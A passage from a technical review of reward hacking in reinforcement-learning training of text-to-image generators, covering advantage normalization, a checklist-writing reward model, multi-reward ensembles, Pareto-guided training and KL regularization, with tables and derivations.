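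The results are nonetheless good when the reward comes from a narrow task. Shao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text, without a KL penalty, and measured image quality with DeQA. The DeQA score fell from 4.07 to 3.66 with Flow-GRPO, but only to 3.88 when they added the absolute term alone, and only to 3.98 with the full method. Adding the absolute term alone also raised text accuracy slightly, from 0.93 to 0.94. The version with the absolute term still had better average quality scores than Flow-GRPO when the two were compared at equal text accuracy, which is the right comparison for reward hacking.

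On object counts, colours and positions, the full method scored 0.97 on GenEval and 3.45 on DeQA, which measures image quality, while Flow-GRPO scored 0.95 and 2.77. Both quality scores were well below the untrained model's 4.07. When the reward was PickScore, the learned preference model among the three rewards tested, the two methods hardly differed on DeQA (4.18 against 4.16), and the full method had a lower LAION aesthetic score (5.97 against 6.15). The evidence is therefore weakest for learned preference models, the kind of reward that the argument about inflated differences mainly concerns.

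### Do smaller updates still point towards the bias?

Wang and colleagues object that shrinking the advantages only slows the generator's movement towards whatever the scorer overrates, because each smaller update still points that way. This is correct for a single group, since dividing all its advantages by a different number changes the length of the update but not its direction.

A batch contains many groups, however, and changing their relative weights does change the direction of the combined update. Suppose that in every group the scorer's bias towards saturated colours has a standard deviation of 0.001 and its random noise has one of 0.003. True quality has a standard deviation of 0.001 in a close group and 0.1 in a wide one, and the three are unrelated. The average product of the advantages with standardized quality or saturation, used earlier to measure a group's pull, gives these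 totals for one group of each kind:

| Advantage | Pull towards quality | Pull towards saturation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by the group's standard deviation | 0.30 + 1.00 = 1.30 | 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.31 | 4 to 1 |
| Score minus mean only | 0.001 + 0.1 = 0.101 | 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002 | 50 to 1 |

Without the division, the generator's saturation increases by about a twelfth as much for the same gain in quality. The objection is therefore too strong as long as some groups still contain real differences in quality.

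It becomes correct once those differences disappear. If the scores within every group are close, quality and saturation influence the updates equally under both methods, and removing the division only makes the updates smaller. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation instead doesn't make them smaller. The change can also backfire if the bias causes the score differences. A group in which a few garish pictures score much higher than the rest has a large standard deviation, so it would gain influence.

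The SLAS experiment fits this mixed answer. The SLAS model reached a higher HPS-v2.1 score than the DanceGRPO model and lost less in Style, so the change did more than slow training down. But its Style score was still 3.9 points below the untrained generator's, so some of the bias probably still affected training.

### A reward model that writes a checklist

If changing the advantages can't remove a bias, the scores themselves have to improve. The Thinking Reward Model (TRM) from *Think Before You Score* is a pointwise reward model built on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. It first decides what to check in each case, whereas RationalRewards writes critiques under fixed headings.

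For text-to-image generation, TRM receives the prompt and one picture and works in four steps:

1. It writes a checklist of typically 8 to 14 points, most of them about the prompt, with two or three each on aesthetics and technical quality.
2. It answers each point with a yes or no, and counts an uncertain case as a no.
3. It summarizes the answers under prompt alignment, aesthetics and technical quality.
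4. It gives a final score from 0 to 10.

TRM bases the final score on the share of checklist points passed, but can lower it for a serious fault that the checklist missed. This adjustment can also let a bias enter the score without appearing in any of the answers.

The checklist depends on the picture as well as the prompt, so two images in the same GRPO group may be scored on different questions. One might lose marks for a badly drawn hand while the other's checklist never mentions hands. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem for language models by writing the criteria from the prompt alone and applying them to every response. This would suit GRPO's comparisons within a group better, but a checklist written in advance can't anticipate every visual defect. The paper also turns off division by the standard deviation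 when training on these scores, but its main results don't include a run that kept it.

The developers first trained TRM on about 20,000 image-generation and 28,000 image-editing examples. A larger model drafted the checklists and scores, and human experts reviewed and corrected them. This training treats each image separately, so it doesn't directly teach TRM to distinguish between two images of similar quality. The developers therefore added a second stage with about 4,000 pairs in which one image was preferred to the other.

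### Learning from pairs without extreme scores

In this second stage, the reward model itself is the one that reinforcement learning trains. For each pair, TRM writes eight evaluations of the preferred image and eight of the rejected one, each without seeing the other image. The developers first rewarded an evaluation with a Bradley–Terry probability, averaged over the evaluations of the other image:

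$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i^+-s_j^- -m)/\tau}}$$

Here $s_i^+$ and $s_j^-$ are scores for the preferred and rejected images, $m$ is a margin, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the probability rises. The probability grows as the gap between the scores widens, even after the preferred image scores higher. TRM's scores for preferred images kept rising and its scores for rejected ones kept falling, a pattern its developers call score polarization.

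GRPO may help to push a reward model's scores apart even when the probability is close to 1 and the reward hardly changes. With $m = 0$ and $\tau = 0.1$, on a scale from 0 to 1, widening the gap from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the probability only from 0.993 to 0.998. But the developers use GRPO here too and divide by the standard deviation over all 16 evaluations, which can turn those small differences in reward into full-sized advantages. The same inflation affects image generators.

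The problem comes from maximizing the probability, not from the Bradley–Terry model as such. Suppose 75% of people prefer the first of two images. Fitting the model to their choices in the usual way, by maximizing the logarithm of the probability it gives them, leads to a predicted preference of 75% and a score difference of about 1.1. If the model instead earns the probability itself as a reward, its expected reward with $m = 0$ is

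$$0.75\,M + 0.25\,(1-M) = 0.25 + 0.5\,M$$

which is highest when $M$ is as close to 1 as possible. The model then does best by separating the images completely, although a quarter of people disagree. HPSv2 and PickScore learned from human choices by fitting probabilities, so they don't face the same pressure.

Polarized scores would make a poor training reward because, if most good images score close to 10, the scores in a group don't show which is best. ORM had a similar problem in Hong and colleagues' test.

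The developers' solution, Pairwise Dual-Group Relative Policy Optimization (PD-GRPO), gives an evaluation a reward of 1 if its score is on the right side of the other image's average by more than the margin, and 0 otherwise:

$$r = \begin{cases}\mathbb{1}(s-\mu^- > m) & \text{for the preferred image}\\ \mathbb{1}(\mu^+ - s > m) & \text{for the rejected image}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average scores of the preferred and the rejected image. The margin on the normalized scores is 0 for image editing and 0.05 for image generation.

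With four evaluations of each image instead of eight, the preferred image might score 0.80, 0.78, 0.73 and 0.69, averaging 0.75, and the rejected one 0.73, 0.69, 0.68 and 0.66, averaging 0.69. If the margin is 0.05, the preferred image's scores of 0.80 and 0.78 earn a reward, as do the rejected image's scores of 0.69 or less. The score of 0.80 earns no more than 0.78. Once all the evaluations clear the margin, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the pair no longer pushes the scores apart. The developers' plot of the two score distributions shows the polarization under the Bradley–Terry reward but not under PD-GRPO.

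### How accurate are the new scores?

The second stage improved accuracy modestly. On the text-to-image part of Multimodal Reward Bench 2, TRM agreed with human preferences 65.8% of the time after the first stage and 67.9% after the second. On another benchmark, GenAI-T2I, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.2%. The original Qwen model scored 59.4% and 58.9% on the two benchmarks, so most of the improvement came from the first stage, in which the model learned to write checklists and scores.

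These percentages exclude pairs to which TRM gave equal scores. If ties count as half right, TRM's final accuracy is 63.9% on Multimodal Reward Bench 2 and 68.4% on GenAI-T2I. HPSv3 scored 60.2% and 70.8% on the same benchmarks. It returns a continuous number and should rarely produce ties, so it probably beats TRM on GenAI-T2I when both have to judge every pair.

Fewer ties still help GRPO, because equal scores provide no training signal. The original Qwen model gave equal scores to 56.6% of the pairs in Multimodal Reward Bench 2 and 40.9% in GenAI-T2I. TRM reduced these rates to 20.7% and 12.2%.

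### Training generators on TRM

The developers used TRM as the only reward for three text-to-image generators, in runs without a KL penalty. BAGEL is a model that both understands and generates images, and TIIF is a benchmark of how well pictures follow short and long instructions:

| Generator | GenEval | DPG-Bench | TIIF-Short | TIIF-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.66 → 0.73 | 83.84 → 85.28 | 70.84 → 77.60 | 74.82 → 81.38 |
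| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.66 → 0.72 | 84.24 → 86.23 | 72.86 → 78.04 | 72.81 → 76.15 |
| BAGEL | 0.86 → 0.89 | 85.07 → 86.60 | 74.91 → 80.68 | 75.62 → 81.43 |

FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score rose by 7 points out of 100 with a pointwise reward, close to the 7.6 points it gained with Pref-GRPO. This shows that a generator can make large gains in prompt fidelity with a pointwise reward. It doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, because the experiments used different judges, group sizes and settings.

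We can't tell how much of this depends on the divisor. The developers divided the advantages by a global standard deviation for BAGEL and Stable Diffusion. They turned that setting off for FLUX.1-dev, but didn't say whether they divided by each group's own standard deviation instead or didn't divide at all.

In image editing, the developers compared TRM with EditScore-72B, a reward model eight times its size, by training the editor SenseNova-U1.5 with rewards from each. By step 300, the standard deviation of the rewards within a group had fallen by 14.9% with TRM and by 50.5% with EditScore-72B. They conclude that TRM's signal remains more informative.

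This conclusion needs more support, because random variation in TRM's written evaluations would also keep the rewards apart. The two editors scored almost the same on the ImgEdit benchmark (4.52 and 4.51). On another benchmark, GEdit-Bench, TRM's editor was slightly ahead in English (8.33 against 8.31) and slightly behind in Chinese (8.34 against 8.37). The larger spread in rewards therefore did not clearly improve the finished edits, although it is useful that TRM matched a much larger reward model.

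*Think Before You Score* doesn't test reward hacking directly. Its three text-to-image benchmarks mainly measure whether a picture follows its prompt, and the run with UnifiedReward showed that such scores can rise while pictures turn dark. The paper includes example pictures that look fine, but it doesn't report human ratings of the trained generators, measure colour or diversity, or test much longer training. The editing results are a little more informative, because GEdit-Bench also rates visual quality. That rating rose for every editor tested, for example from 7.63 to 7.83 for SenseNova-U1.5 in English.

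### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment seems to compare pairwise rewards with pointwise rewards without group normalization, using the same judge for both. Wang and colleagues trained on UnifiedReward's scores and on win rates computed from those scores, but divided both by the group's standard deviation. Sun and colleagues changed the divisor but did not train with pairwise rewards. *Think Before You Score* argues for pointwise rewards but doesn't train a generator on pairwise rewards.

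Extending the experiment suggested earlier could fill this gap. That experiment trains a generator once with division by the group's standard deviation and once with a fixed divisor. The extension would add two runs that use win rates instead of scores, and it would need a judge that can both score single images and compare pairs. People would then rate how natural the images look at checkpoints with equal prompt fidelity.

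The run with win rates and a fixed divisor would be interesting because it could combine pairwise comparison with giving near-ties less weight, which researchers have so far tested only separately. If the judge reports each image's probability of winning instead of only naming a winner, two nearly identical images can both get close to 50%. Their win rates would then hardly differ, and without division by the group's standard deviation, that small difference would have little effect on the generator.

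## Does combining several rewards prevent hacking?

A generator that trains on several rewards at once has to satisfy all of them. This makes hacking harder if the reward models make different mistakes, but the generator can still exploit any mistake they share. In experiments, combined rewards usually improved prompt fidelity but did not eliminate oversaturated colours or malformed objects.

### Four ways to combine scores

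The most common method is a weighted sum. If $K$ reward models give an image the scores $R_1, \dots, R_K$, its combined reward is

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k R_k$$

where the developer chooses the weights $w_k$. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes two more cautious rules from work on language models. One takes the lowest of the scores. The other takes their mean and subtracts a penalty that grows with the disagreement between them.

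Pareto selection compares images on each reward separately instead of merging the scores. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The algorithm keeps the images that no other image dominates.

Suppose a generator makes three pictures of a street. Scorer A is accurate except that it gives garish pictures three points too many, and scorer B gives three points too many to pictures with almost nothing in them. The penalty here is one standard deviation of the two scores:

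| Picture | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Garish | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Nearly empty | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 5 | 5 |

Each scorer alone ranks a bad picture highest, but the mean, the minimum and the penalized mean all rank the natural one highest. Pareto selection keeps all three pictures because none scores higher than another on both scorers.

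If B is replaced with a scorer that has the same weakness as A, both give the garish picture an 8. Its mean and minimum are then 8, and the penalty is zero because the scorers agree. The garish picture also dominates the other two, so all four rules choose it. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which uses a disagreement penalty in a recommender system, notes that the penalty can't correct a bias shared by every member of the ensemble.

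Averaging can fail even when the errors differ. If the generator produces colours so strong that A overrates them by 6 points instead of 3, the garish picture scores 11 from A and 5 from the other scorer. Its mean of 8 is higher than the natural picture's, while its minimum is still 5. But taking the minimum gives a good picture a low reward whenever one scorer underrates it. It also requires scores on the same scale, or the minimum will always come from the scorer with the smallest numbers.

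How much an ensemble helps with random errors depends on their correlation. If each scorer's error has variance $v$ and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the error of the mean has variance

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, four scorers reduce the variance to 62.5% of $v$, and no number of scorers can reduce it below 50%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites earlier language-model research in which ensembles were more robust when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they shared one pretrained model. It also cites a finding that disagreement between members fine-tuned from the same model was only weakly related to their errors. Image generation may have the same problem, because HPSv2, PickScore and the LAION predictor all build on CLIP.

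### How one reward can dominate a sum

Equal weights don't give rewards equal influence. In GRPO, a reward matters more if its scores vary more within a group. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, report how much four scorers varied over 50 images for the same prompt. Two of the scorers, ICT and HP, come from the group's earlier paper on CLIP's low scores for detailed images. ICT measures how fully a picture contains what the prompt describes, and HP estimates human preference. The shares in the last column assume that the four scores are unrelated:

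| Scorer | Standard deviation | Share of the variance of an equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|
| ICT | 0.09 | 90% |
| CLIP | 0.03 | 10% |
| HPS | 0.007 | 0.5% |
| HP | 0.0006 | 0.004% |

ICT would determine almost every advantage, and HP would have almost no effect. Dividing the sum by the group's standard deviation doesn't help, since it rescales all four parts equally. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) observed this effect in speech generation. Without a correction for spread, the reward with the larger standard deviation rose faster than the other.

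A common remedy is to normalize each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{R_k^i-\text{mean}(R_k)}{\text{std}(R_k)}$$

*GDPO* (2026) introduced separate normalization of each reward for language models, with a further normalization over the whole batch, and *Multi-GRPO* (2025) applies separate normalization to text-to-image training. *APE* (2026), a system that rewrites prompts for image generators, points out that separate normalization also preserves information lost when rewards are simply summed. Suppose one of eight images has correctly spelled text but poor colours, and four others have good colours but misspelled text. If each success earns one point, all five images have the same sum and so the same advantage. With separate normalization and equal weights, the correctly spelled image gets an advantage of 1.65 and the other four get 0.62, because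 correct spelling was rarer.

The drawback is that every reward now gets full weight in every group, however close its scores are. HP's differences of a few ten-thousandths would count as much as ICT's differences of a tenth, so near-ties are again inflated, this time for each reward. Dividing each reward by a fixed number, such as its typical spread over many prompts, would put the rewards on one scale without inflating near-ties.

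Spread matters less when training uses the reward models' gradients. Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo this way on an equal-weight sum of the four scores. Compared with the untrained generator, the HPS score rose for 83% of prompts and the ICT score for only 51%, although ICT had a much larger spread. Training with gradients depends more on how strongly a score responds to small changes in the picture, and HPS was evidently the easiest to raise.

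### Adding CLIP to HPSv2

Wang and colleagues tried the simplest combination in one of their baselines, training FLUX.1-dev on the sum of HPSv2 and plain CLIP scores:

| Measure | Untrained | HPSv2 | HPSv2 + CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench, overall | 61.30 | 58.77 | 61.81 |
| UniGenBench, Style | 83.90 | 75.20 | 84.92 |
| UniGenBench, Grammar | 60.96 | 58.02 | 59.36 |
| GenEval | 62.92 | 59.31 | 64.85 |
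| T2I-CompBench | 48.17 | 46.77 | 49.18 |

Adding CLIP reversed the loss of prompt fidelity, raising the UniGenBench score by 3.04 points to 0.51 points above the untrained model. Training on UnifiedReward alone gave a score of 63.62, so a better single judge improved prompt fidelity more than adding a second CLIP-based score did.

The pictures improved less than the benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues say that combining the rewards only partly reduced reward hacking, and their examples still show it. We would expect this, because an oversaturated picture can still match its prompt. CLIP counteracts prompt drift, but HPSv2 can keep rewarding stronger colours.

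It is also possible that CLIP slowed the hacking without preventing any of it. Part of each update now serves the CLIP score, so HPSv2 has less influence at any given step. Wang and colleagues don't compare the two runs at equal HPSv2 scores, which would settle the question. (In their table for the noise experiment, the row labelled HPSv2+CLIP repeats the figures of the HPSv2-only run, apparently by mistake.)

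A weighted sum also lets a generator trade one reward for another, for example by accepting a slightly worse match to the prompt in return for a large gain in colour. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite prompts for an image generator, avoids this by giving zero reward to any image whose CLIP similarity to the original prompt is below a threshold. Above the threshold, the reward depends on how much the LAION aesthetic score improved over an image made from the original prompt. An oversaturated image that passes the CLIP test can still earn a high reward.

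### Adding CLIP to pairwise rewards

Wang and colleagues also added a CLIP reward to Pref-GRPO. The UniGenBench score rose from 69.46 to 70.02 and the GenEval score from 70.53 to 71.26, but all four quality scores fell slightly, including the LAION aesthetic score (from 6.52 to 6.44) and PickScore (from 23.02 to 22.86). They saw no obvious reward hacking and concluded that the pairwise reward stabilizes training on the CLIP reward.

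CLIP may have had too little influence to do harm. Win rates in a consistently ranked group of eight images have a standard deviation of 0.33. If the standard deviation of CLIP scores is about 0.03, as Ba and colleagues measured on another generator, CLIP would contribute less than 1% of the variance in an unweighted sum of the two rewards. Wang and colleagues don't report the weight they used or say whether they normalized the two rewards separately. They also show no results for training on CLIP alone, so it isn't clear that CLIP would have been hacked without the pairwise reward.

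### Combining a preference score with an object detector

HPS and the object detector Grounding DINO should make a better pair, because they measure different things and led to different failures when Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on each alone. Training on HPS produced striking colours and misplaced objects, while training on Grounding DINO produced plain scenes with the objects in the centre.

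Combining the rewards helped. On WISE, where GPT-4o rates the pictures, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on HPS alone scored below the untrained model in realism and consistency with the prompt. The model trained on both rewards scored above the untrained model on both measures, with 0.570 for realism and 0.478 for consistency, and its aesthetic rating was higher than that of the model trained on HPS alone.

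But the pictures were still saturated, and Hong and colleagues think that HPS gains continued to dominate training. Structural defects such as distorted rackets and duplicated limbs also persisted. In their test with 202 pairs of clean and defective pictures, HPS was hardly better than guessing at identifying the clean one, and Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. Grounding DINO detects whether a tennis racket is present, so a bent racket can still score well. Adding the two scores can't penalize bent rackets because neither score does so on its own.

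Adding more rewards didn't solve this either. Hong and colleagues also used the ensemble from T2I-R1, an earlier training method, which adds ORM and a visual question-answering model to HPS and Grounding DINO. On WISE's overall score, the 7B model did no better with four rewards than with two (0.5157 against 0.5161). With either set of rewards, adding one aimed directly at artifacts raised realism further.

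### ArtifactReward

That added reward, ArtifactReward, is a question put to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose vision-language model. Hong and colleagues didn't change the model's weights. They started from a short question about whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts, and used about 200 labelled images from image generators to improve the wording automatically:

1. The model answers the current question for the labelled images, and the procedure collects the images it gets wrong.
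2. A language model looks at some of these errors, suggests what is wrong with the question and writes new versions.
3. The procedure scores every version by how much probability it leads the model to give the correct labels.
4. It keeps the best versions and repeats the process.

One resulting question asks about irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the probability of answering "no", counting only the two possible answers:

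$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, tied in 2 and scored it lower in 39, an accuracy of 0.80. The best existing scorer, ImageReward, reached 0.68. Hong and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test pairs separate from the images used to write the question, so the accuracy on new pictures could be lower.

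They then added ArtifactReward to each of their training set-ups. WiScore, the overall score on WISE, gives consistency a weight of 0.7, realism 0.2 and aesthetic quality 0.1:

| Model and rewards | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality | WiScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.3185 | 0.4805 | 0.5960 | 0.3787 |
| 1B, with ArtifactReward | 0.3335 | 0.5765 | 0.5210 | 0.4009 |
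| 7B, HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.4780 | 0.5697 | 0.6755 | 0.5161 |
| 7B, with ArtifactReward | 0.4775 | 0.6470 | 0.5880 | 0.5225 |

Realism rose by 0.096 for the smaller model and 0.077 for the larger one, while aesthetic quality fell by 0.075 and 0.088. Hong and colleagues attribute the aesthetic decline to less exaggerated colours. If so, some of the decline may be a correction, because GPT-4o had given high aesthetic ratings to HPS-trained pictures that Hong and colleagues considered oversaturated.

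Results on other benchmarks are mostly consistent with this, but not for every combination of rewards. On LMM4LMM, which uses two fine-tuned models to score perceived quality and match to the prompt, the 7B model trained on HPS and Grounding DINO scored 1.0156 without ArtifactReward and 1.0152 with it. All these benchmarks use models as judges, and the paper reports no human ratings of the trained generators.

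### Can a generator hack ArtifactReward?

Nothing in ArtifactReward's design rules out hacking. It was wrong on 39 of the 202 pairs, and a generator could learn to make the kinds of defect it misses. The generator could also avoid difficult content. A picture with hidden hands and a blurred background has few places for a visible artifact, and the question doesn't cover whether anything is missing. The other rewards in the ensemble should limit this, since Grounding DINO penalizes missing objects and HPS probably penalizes dull pictures.

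Hong and colleagues don't test for hacking of ArtifactReward. The higher realism ratings suggest that the generator didn't exploit it badly within their training runs, although GPT-4o and Qwen might miss some of the same defects as ArtifactReward. A better test would be to train for much longer and have people count defects at several checkpoints. If the ArtifactReward score kept rising while the defect count stopped falling or went up, the generator would have started to exploit the reward.

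Hong and colleagues call the reward adaptive, which seems to mean that developers can fit the question to the defects they find in a small set of labelled pictures. They don't describe updating the question while the generator trains. A developer could do this with little effort by labelling new pictures and rerunning their procedure whenever a new defect appears. That would remove one weakness of a frozen reward model, but someone would have to notice the new defect first.

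### Selecting images by Pareto dominance

Pareto selection doesn't depend on reward weights or scales because it uses only the order of the images on each reward. *POCA* (2026) applies it within GRPO groups to generators that render text, where spelling and visual appeal can conflict. Non-dominated images provide the positive signal. Running the same procedure on reversed scores finds the clearly poor images, which provide the negative signal. All other images get an advantage of zero.

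Keeping only the non-dominated images removes fewer images as rewards are added, because each image is more likely to beat any other on at least one reward. If the rewards are unrelated, an average of 2.7 images in a group of eight are non-dominated with two rewards, and 5.8 with four. As the street example showed, the non-dominated set can include a garish picture that scores well on only one reward.

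Ba and colleagues use the Pareto idea to set a target instead. They argue that hacking arises because developers train towards one global reward level $C$, although the highest score that a natural picture can reach differs from prompt to prompt. The usual loss is $C - \sum_k w_k R_k$. But $C$ is a constant, so it disappears from the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\Big(C-\sum_k w_k R_k\Big) = -\sum_k w_k \nabla_\theta R_k$$

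Changing $C$ therefore has no effect on training. The real problem with this loss is that it gives the generator no stopping point, which their method does provide, at least in its first phase.

Before training, the untrained generator makes 50 images for each prompt. The four scorers rate them, and the non-dominated score combinations form that prompt's Pareto front. During training, the method takes new images that fall short of the front and moves their scores towards it. It matches images to points on the front by optimal transport, which finds the assignment with the lowest total cost:

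$$\min_{\gamma}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\big\lVert \mathbf{R}(x_i)-\mathbf{f}_j\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf{R}(x_i)$ lists the scores of image $i$, $\mathbf{f}_j$ is a point on the front, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the amount of image $i$ that the method assigns to that point. The gradient of this cost passes back through the reward models to the generator. The untrained generator has already produced images with these scores, so the target doesn't require scores beyond the generator's normal range.

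Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compares current pictures with examples of the damage each scorer typically causes. If GPT-4o finds such damage, the method drops that scorer and returns to an earlier checkpoint. It dropped HPS at step 200 because of oversaturation and vertical stripes, and CLIP at step 600 because of pixelated textures. In a separate test on 200 samples, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time.

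After step 800, the method trained only on ICT and HP and took its targets from the generator's current images. Those targets could rise as the generator's scores rose, so protection from hacking depended on these two scorers. Ba and colleagues classify them as strong because they predicted human preferences with 88% accuracy, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP. One of the two test datasets came from the group's earlier paper, so an independent test of the scorers would be useful.

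One result weakens the case for dropping HPS. Ba and colleagues report scores over time for one prompt and say that experts saw hacking caused by HPS from step 200. Yet the average HPS score fell from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.245 at step 300, although a generator exploiting HPS should have raised it. The ICT score rose from 0.78 to 0.87 over the same period.

### What did people prefer?

Ba and colleagues provide the human evidence that most of these experiments lack. Ten people compared pictures from the finished model with those from other versions of the same generator, considering both prompt fidelity and visual appeal:

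| Compared with | Preferred the Pareto-guided model |
|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 76.34% |
| Trained on HP alone | 61.29% |
| Trained on HPS alone | 74.19% |
| Trained on a weighted sum of all four scores | 79.57% |

The full method beat the weighted sum by as much as it beat the untrained generator, which suggests that training on the weighted sum improved the generator little or not at all. Training on HP alone came closest to the full method, so choosing a good scorer may matter more than using several.

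The study used 300 prompts, but one verdict per prompt can't produce these percentages. They all match 93 comparisons, or a multiple of 93. If there were 93 comparisons, the margin of error on the 61.29% would be about ten percentage points, so the lead over HP alone would be real but possibly small.

The method also improved scores from models it didn't train on, which matches the human result. The LAION aesthetic score rose from 6.28 to 6.36, PickScore from 22.74 to 22.82 and ImageReward from 1.15 to 1.18, each the highest of any version tested. These gains are small, and similar scores also rose in runs that visibly damaged the pictures, so the human comparisons are stronger evidence.

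Ba and colleagues also propose measuring the share of images that improve on every reward at once, which is stricter than comparing average scores. With their method, 17.1% of images improved on all four rewards, compared with 13.7% for HP alone and at most 13.4% for the weighted sums. Even with the best method, about 83% of images did not improve on at least one reward.

The experiment doesn't show how much the Pareto targets contributed, because the final model also stopped training on HPS and CLIP. A weighted-sum run using only ICT and HP would show whether people preferred the pictures because of the Pareto method or the two remaining scorers, but the experiment didn't include one.

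## How much does KL regularization protect?

In several experiments, KL regularization, which penalizes the generator for moving away from a reference model, prevented most of the measured damage from reward hacking but usually slowed training. It doesn't correct the reward model's errors, so the generator still learns them, though only to a limited extent.

### What the penalty allows

For a prompt $c$, training with the penalty looks for the distribution of images $p$ that maximizes

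$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[R(x,c)\big] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's distribution and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is the reference distribution, reweighted by an exponential of the reward:

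$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, compare two images under this optimum:

$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x_1,c)-R(x_2,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose two pictures are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, but the reward model scores the more saturated picture 0.03 points too high. With $\beta = 0.01$, the optimal policy is $e^{3}$, or about 20, times as likely to produce the saturated picture as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is only $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35.

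A real improvement worth 0.03 points gets the same factors. If the reward is quality plus error, $R = Q + e$, the exponential splits into $\exp(Q/\beta)\exp(e/\beta)$. A larger $\beta$ therefore weakens the effects of both quality and error, and no value of $\beta$ removes only the effect of the error.

A strong enough KL penalty can keep bizarre images rare. It gives less protection against a mild bias, such as a preference for slightly stronger colours, because the reference model already makes many pictures like that. Suppose the reference model makes a garish picture a million times less often than an ordinary one, and the reward model overrates the garish picture by 0.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the garish picture becomes about 20 times more likely but is still 50,000 times rarer than the ordinary one. With $\beta = 0.01$, the factor is $e^{30}$, and the garish picture becomes about ten million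 times more common than the ordinary one.

### Normalization changes the strength of the penalty

These examples apply $\beta$ to the raw reward, but standard GRPO first divides the reward by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. The effect on the penalty follows from the definition of the advantage. The derivation below is original and does not come from the papers on these methods. Leaving out clipping and treating $\sigma$ as fixed, GRPO's objective for one prompt is

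$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-\bar{R}}{\sigma}\right] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\mathbb{E}[R] - \bar{R} - \beta\sigma\,D_{\text{KL}}\Big)$$

The factor in front and the constant $\bar{R}$ don't affect which distribution is best, so the effective penalty is $\beta\sigma$ instead of $\beta$. It is weakest relative to the reward where the scores are closest together. For the close and wide groups used as examples earlier, with $\beta = 0.04$:

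| | Close group | Wide group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation $\sigma$ | 0.00112 | 0.112 |
| Effective penalty $\beta\sigma$ | 0.000045 | 0.0045 |
| Factor for a score difference of 0.003 | about $10^{29}$ | about 2 |
| The same factor without division by $\sigma$ | 1.08 | 1.08 |

No real training run would reach a factor of $10^{29}$, but its size shows that the penalty barely limits the effect of a 0.003 difference in a near-tied group, even though it limits the effect of the same difference to a factor of 2 elsewhere.

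If the reference model's scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimum lies at a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. Dividing the reward by $\sigma$ changes this to $1/(2\beta^2)$, so the generator can move equally far for every prompt, as with a single small update. The division also lets the same $\beta$ work for rewards in different units, and it strengthens the penalty relative to the reward when $\sigma$ is above 1.

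### The penalty in a flow-matching model

*DPOK* (2023), an early reinforcement learning method for diffusion models, added this penalty to keep the generator from overfitting the reward and losing the skills it started with. Ideally, the penalty would compare the distributions of finished images, but these are hard to calculate because many denoising paths can lead to the same picture. *DPOK* shows that the divergence between these distributions is at most the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, so penalizing every step limits it too.

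In Liu and colleagues' version for flow matching, each step draws from a Gaussian distribution. The trained and reference models use the same amount of noise and differ only in where they centre it, which gives a simple formula for the divergence at one step:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = |\Delta t|\;\frac{\big(2t+(1-t)\,\sigma_t^2\big)^2}{8\,t^2\,\sigma_t^2}\;\big\lVert v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\big\rVert^2$$

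Here $\sigma_t$ is the sampling noise, not the spread of the rewards. The penalty is the squared difference between the velocities predicted by the trained and reference models, multiplied by a weight that depends on the sampling step. Computing it requires running the reference model on the same partly denoised image.

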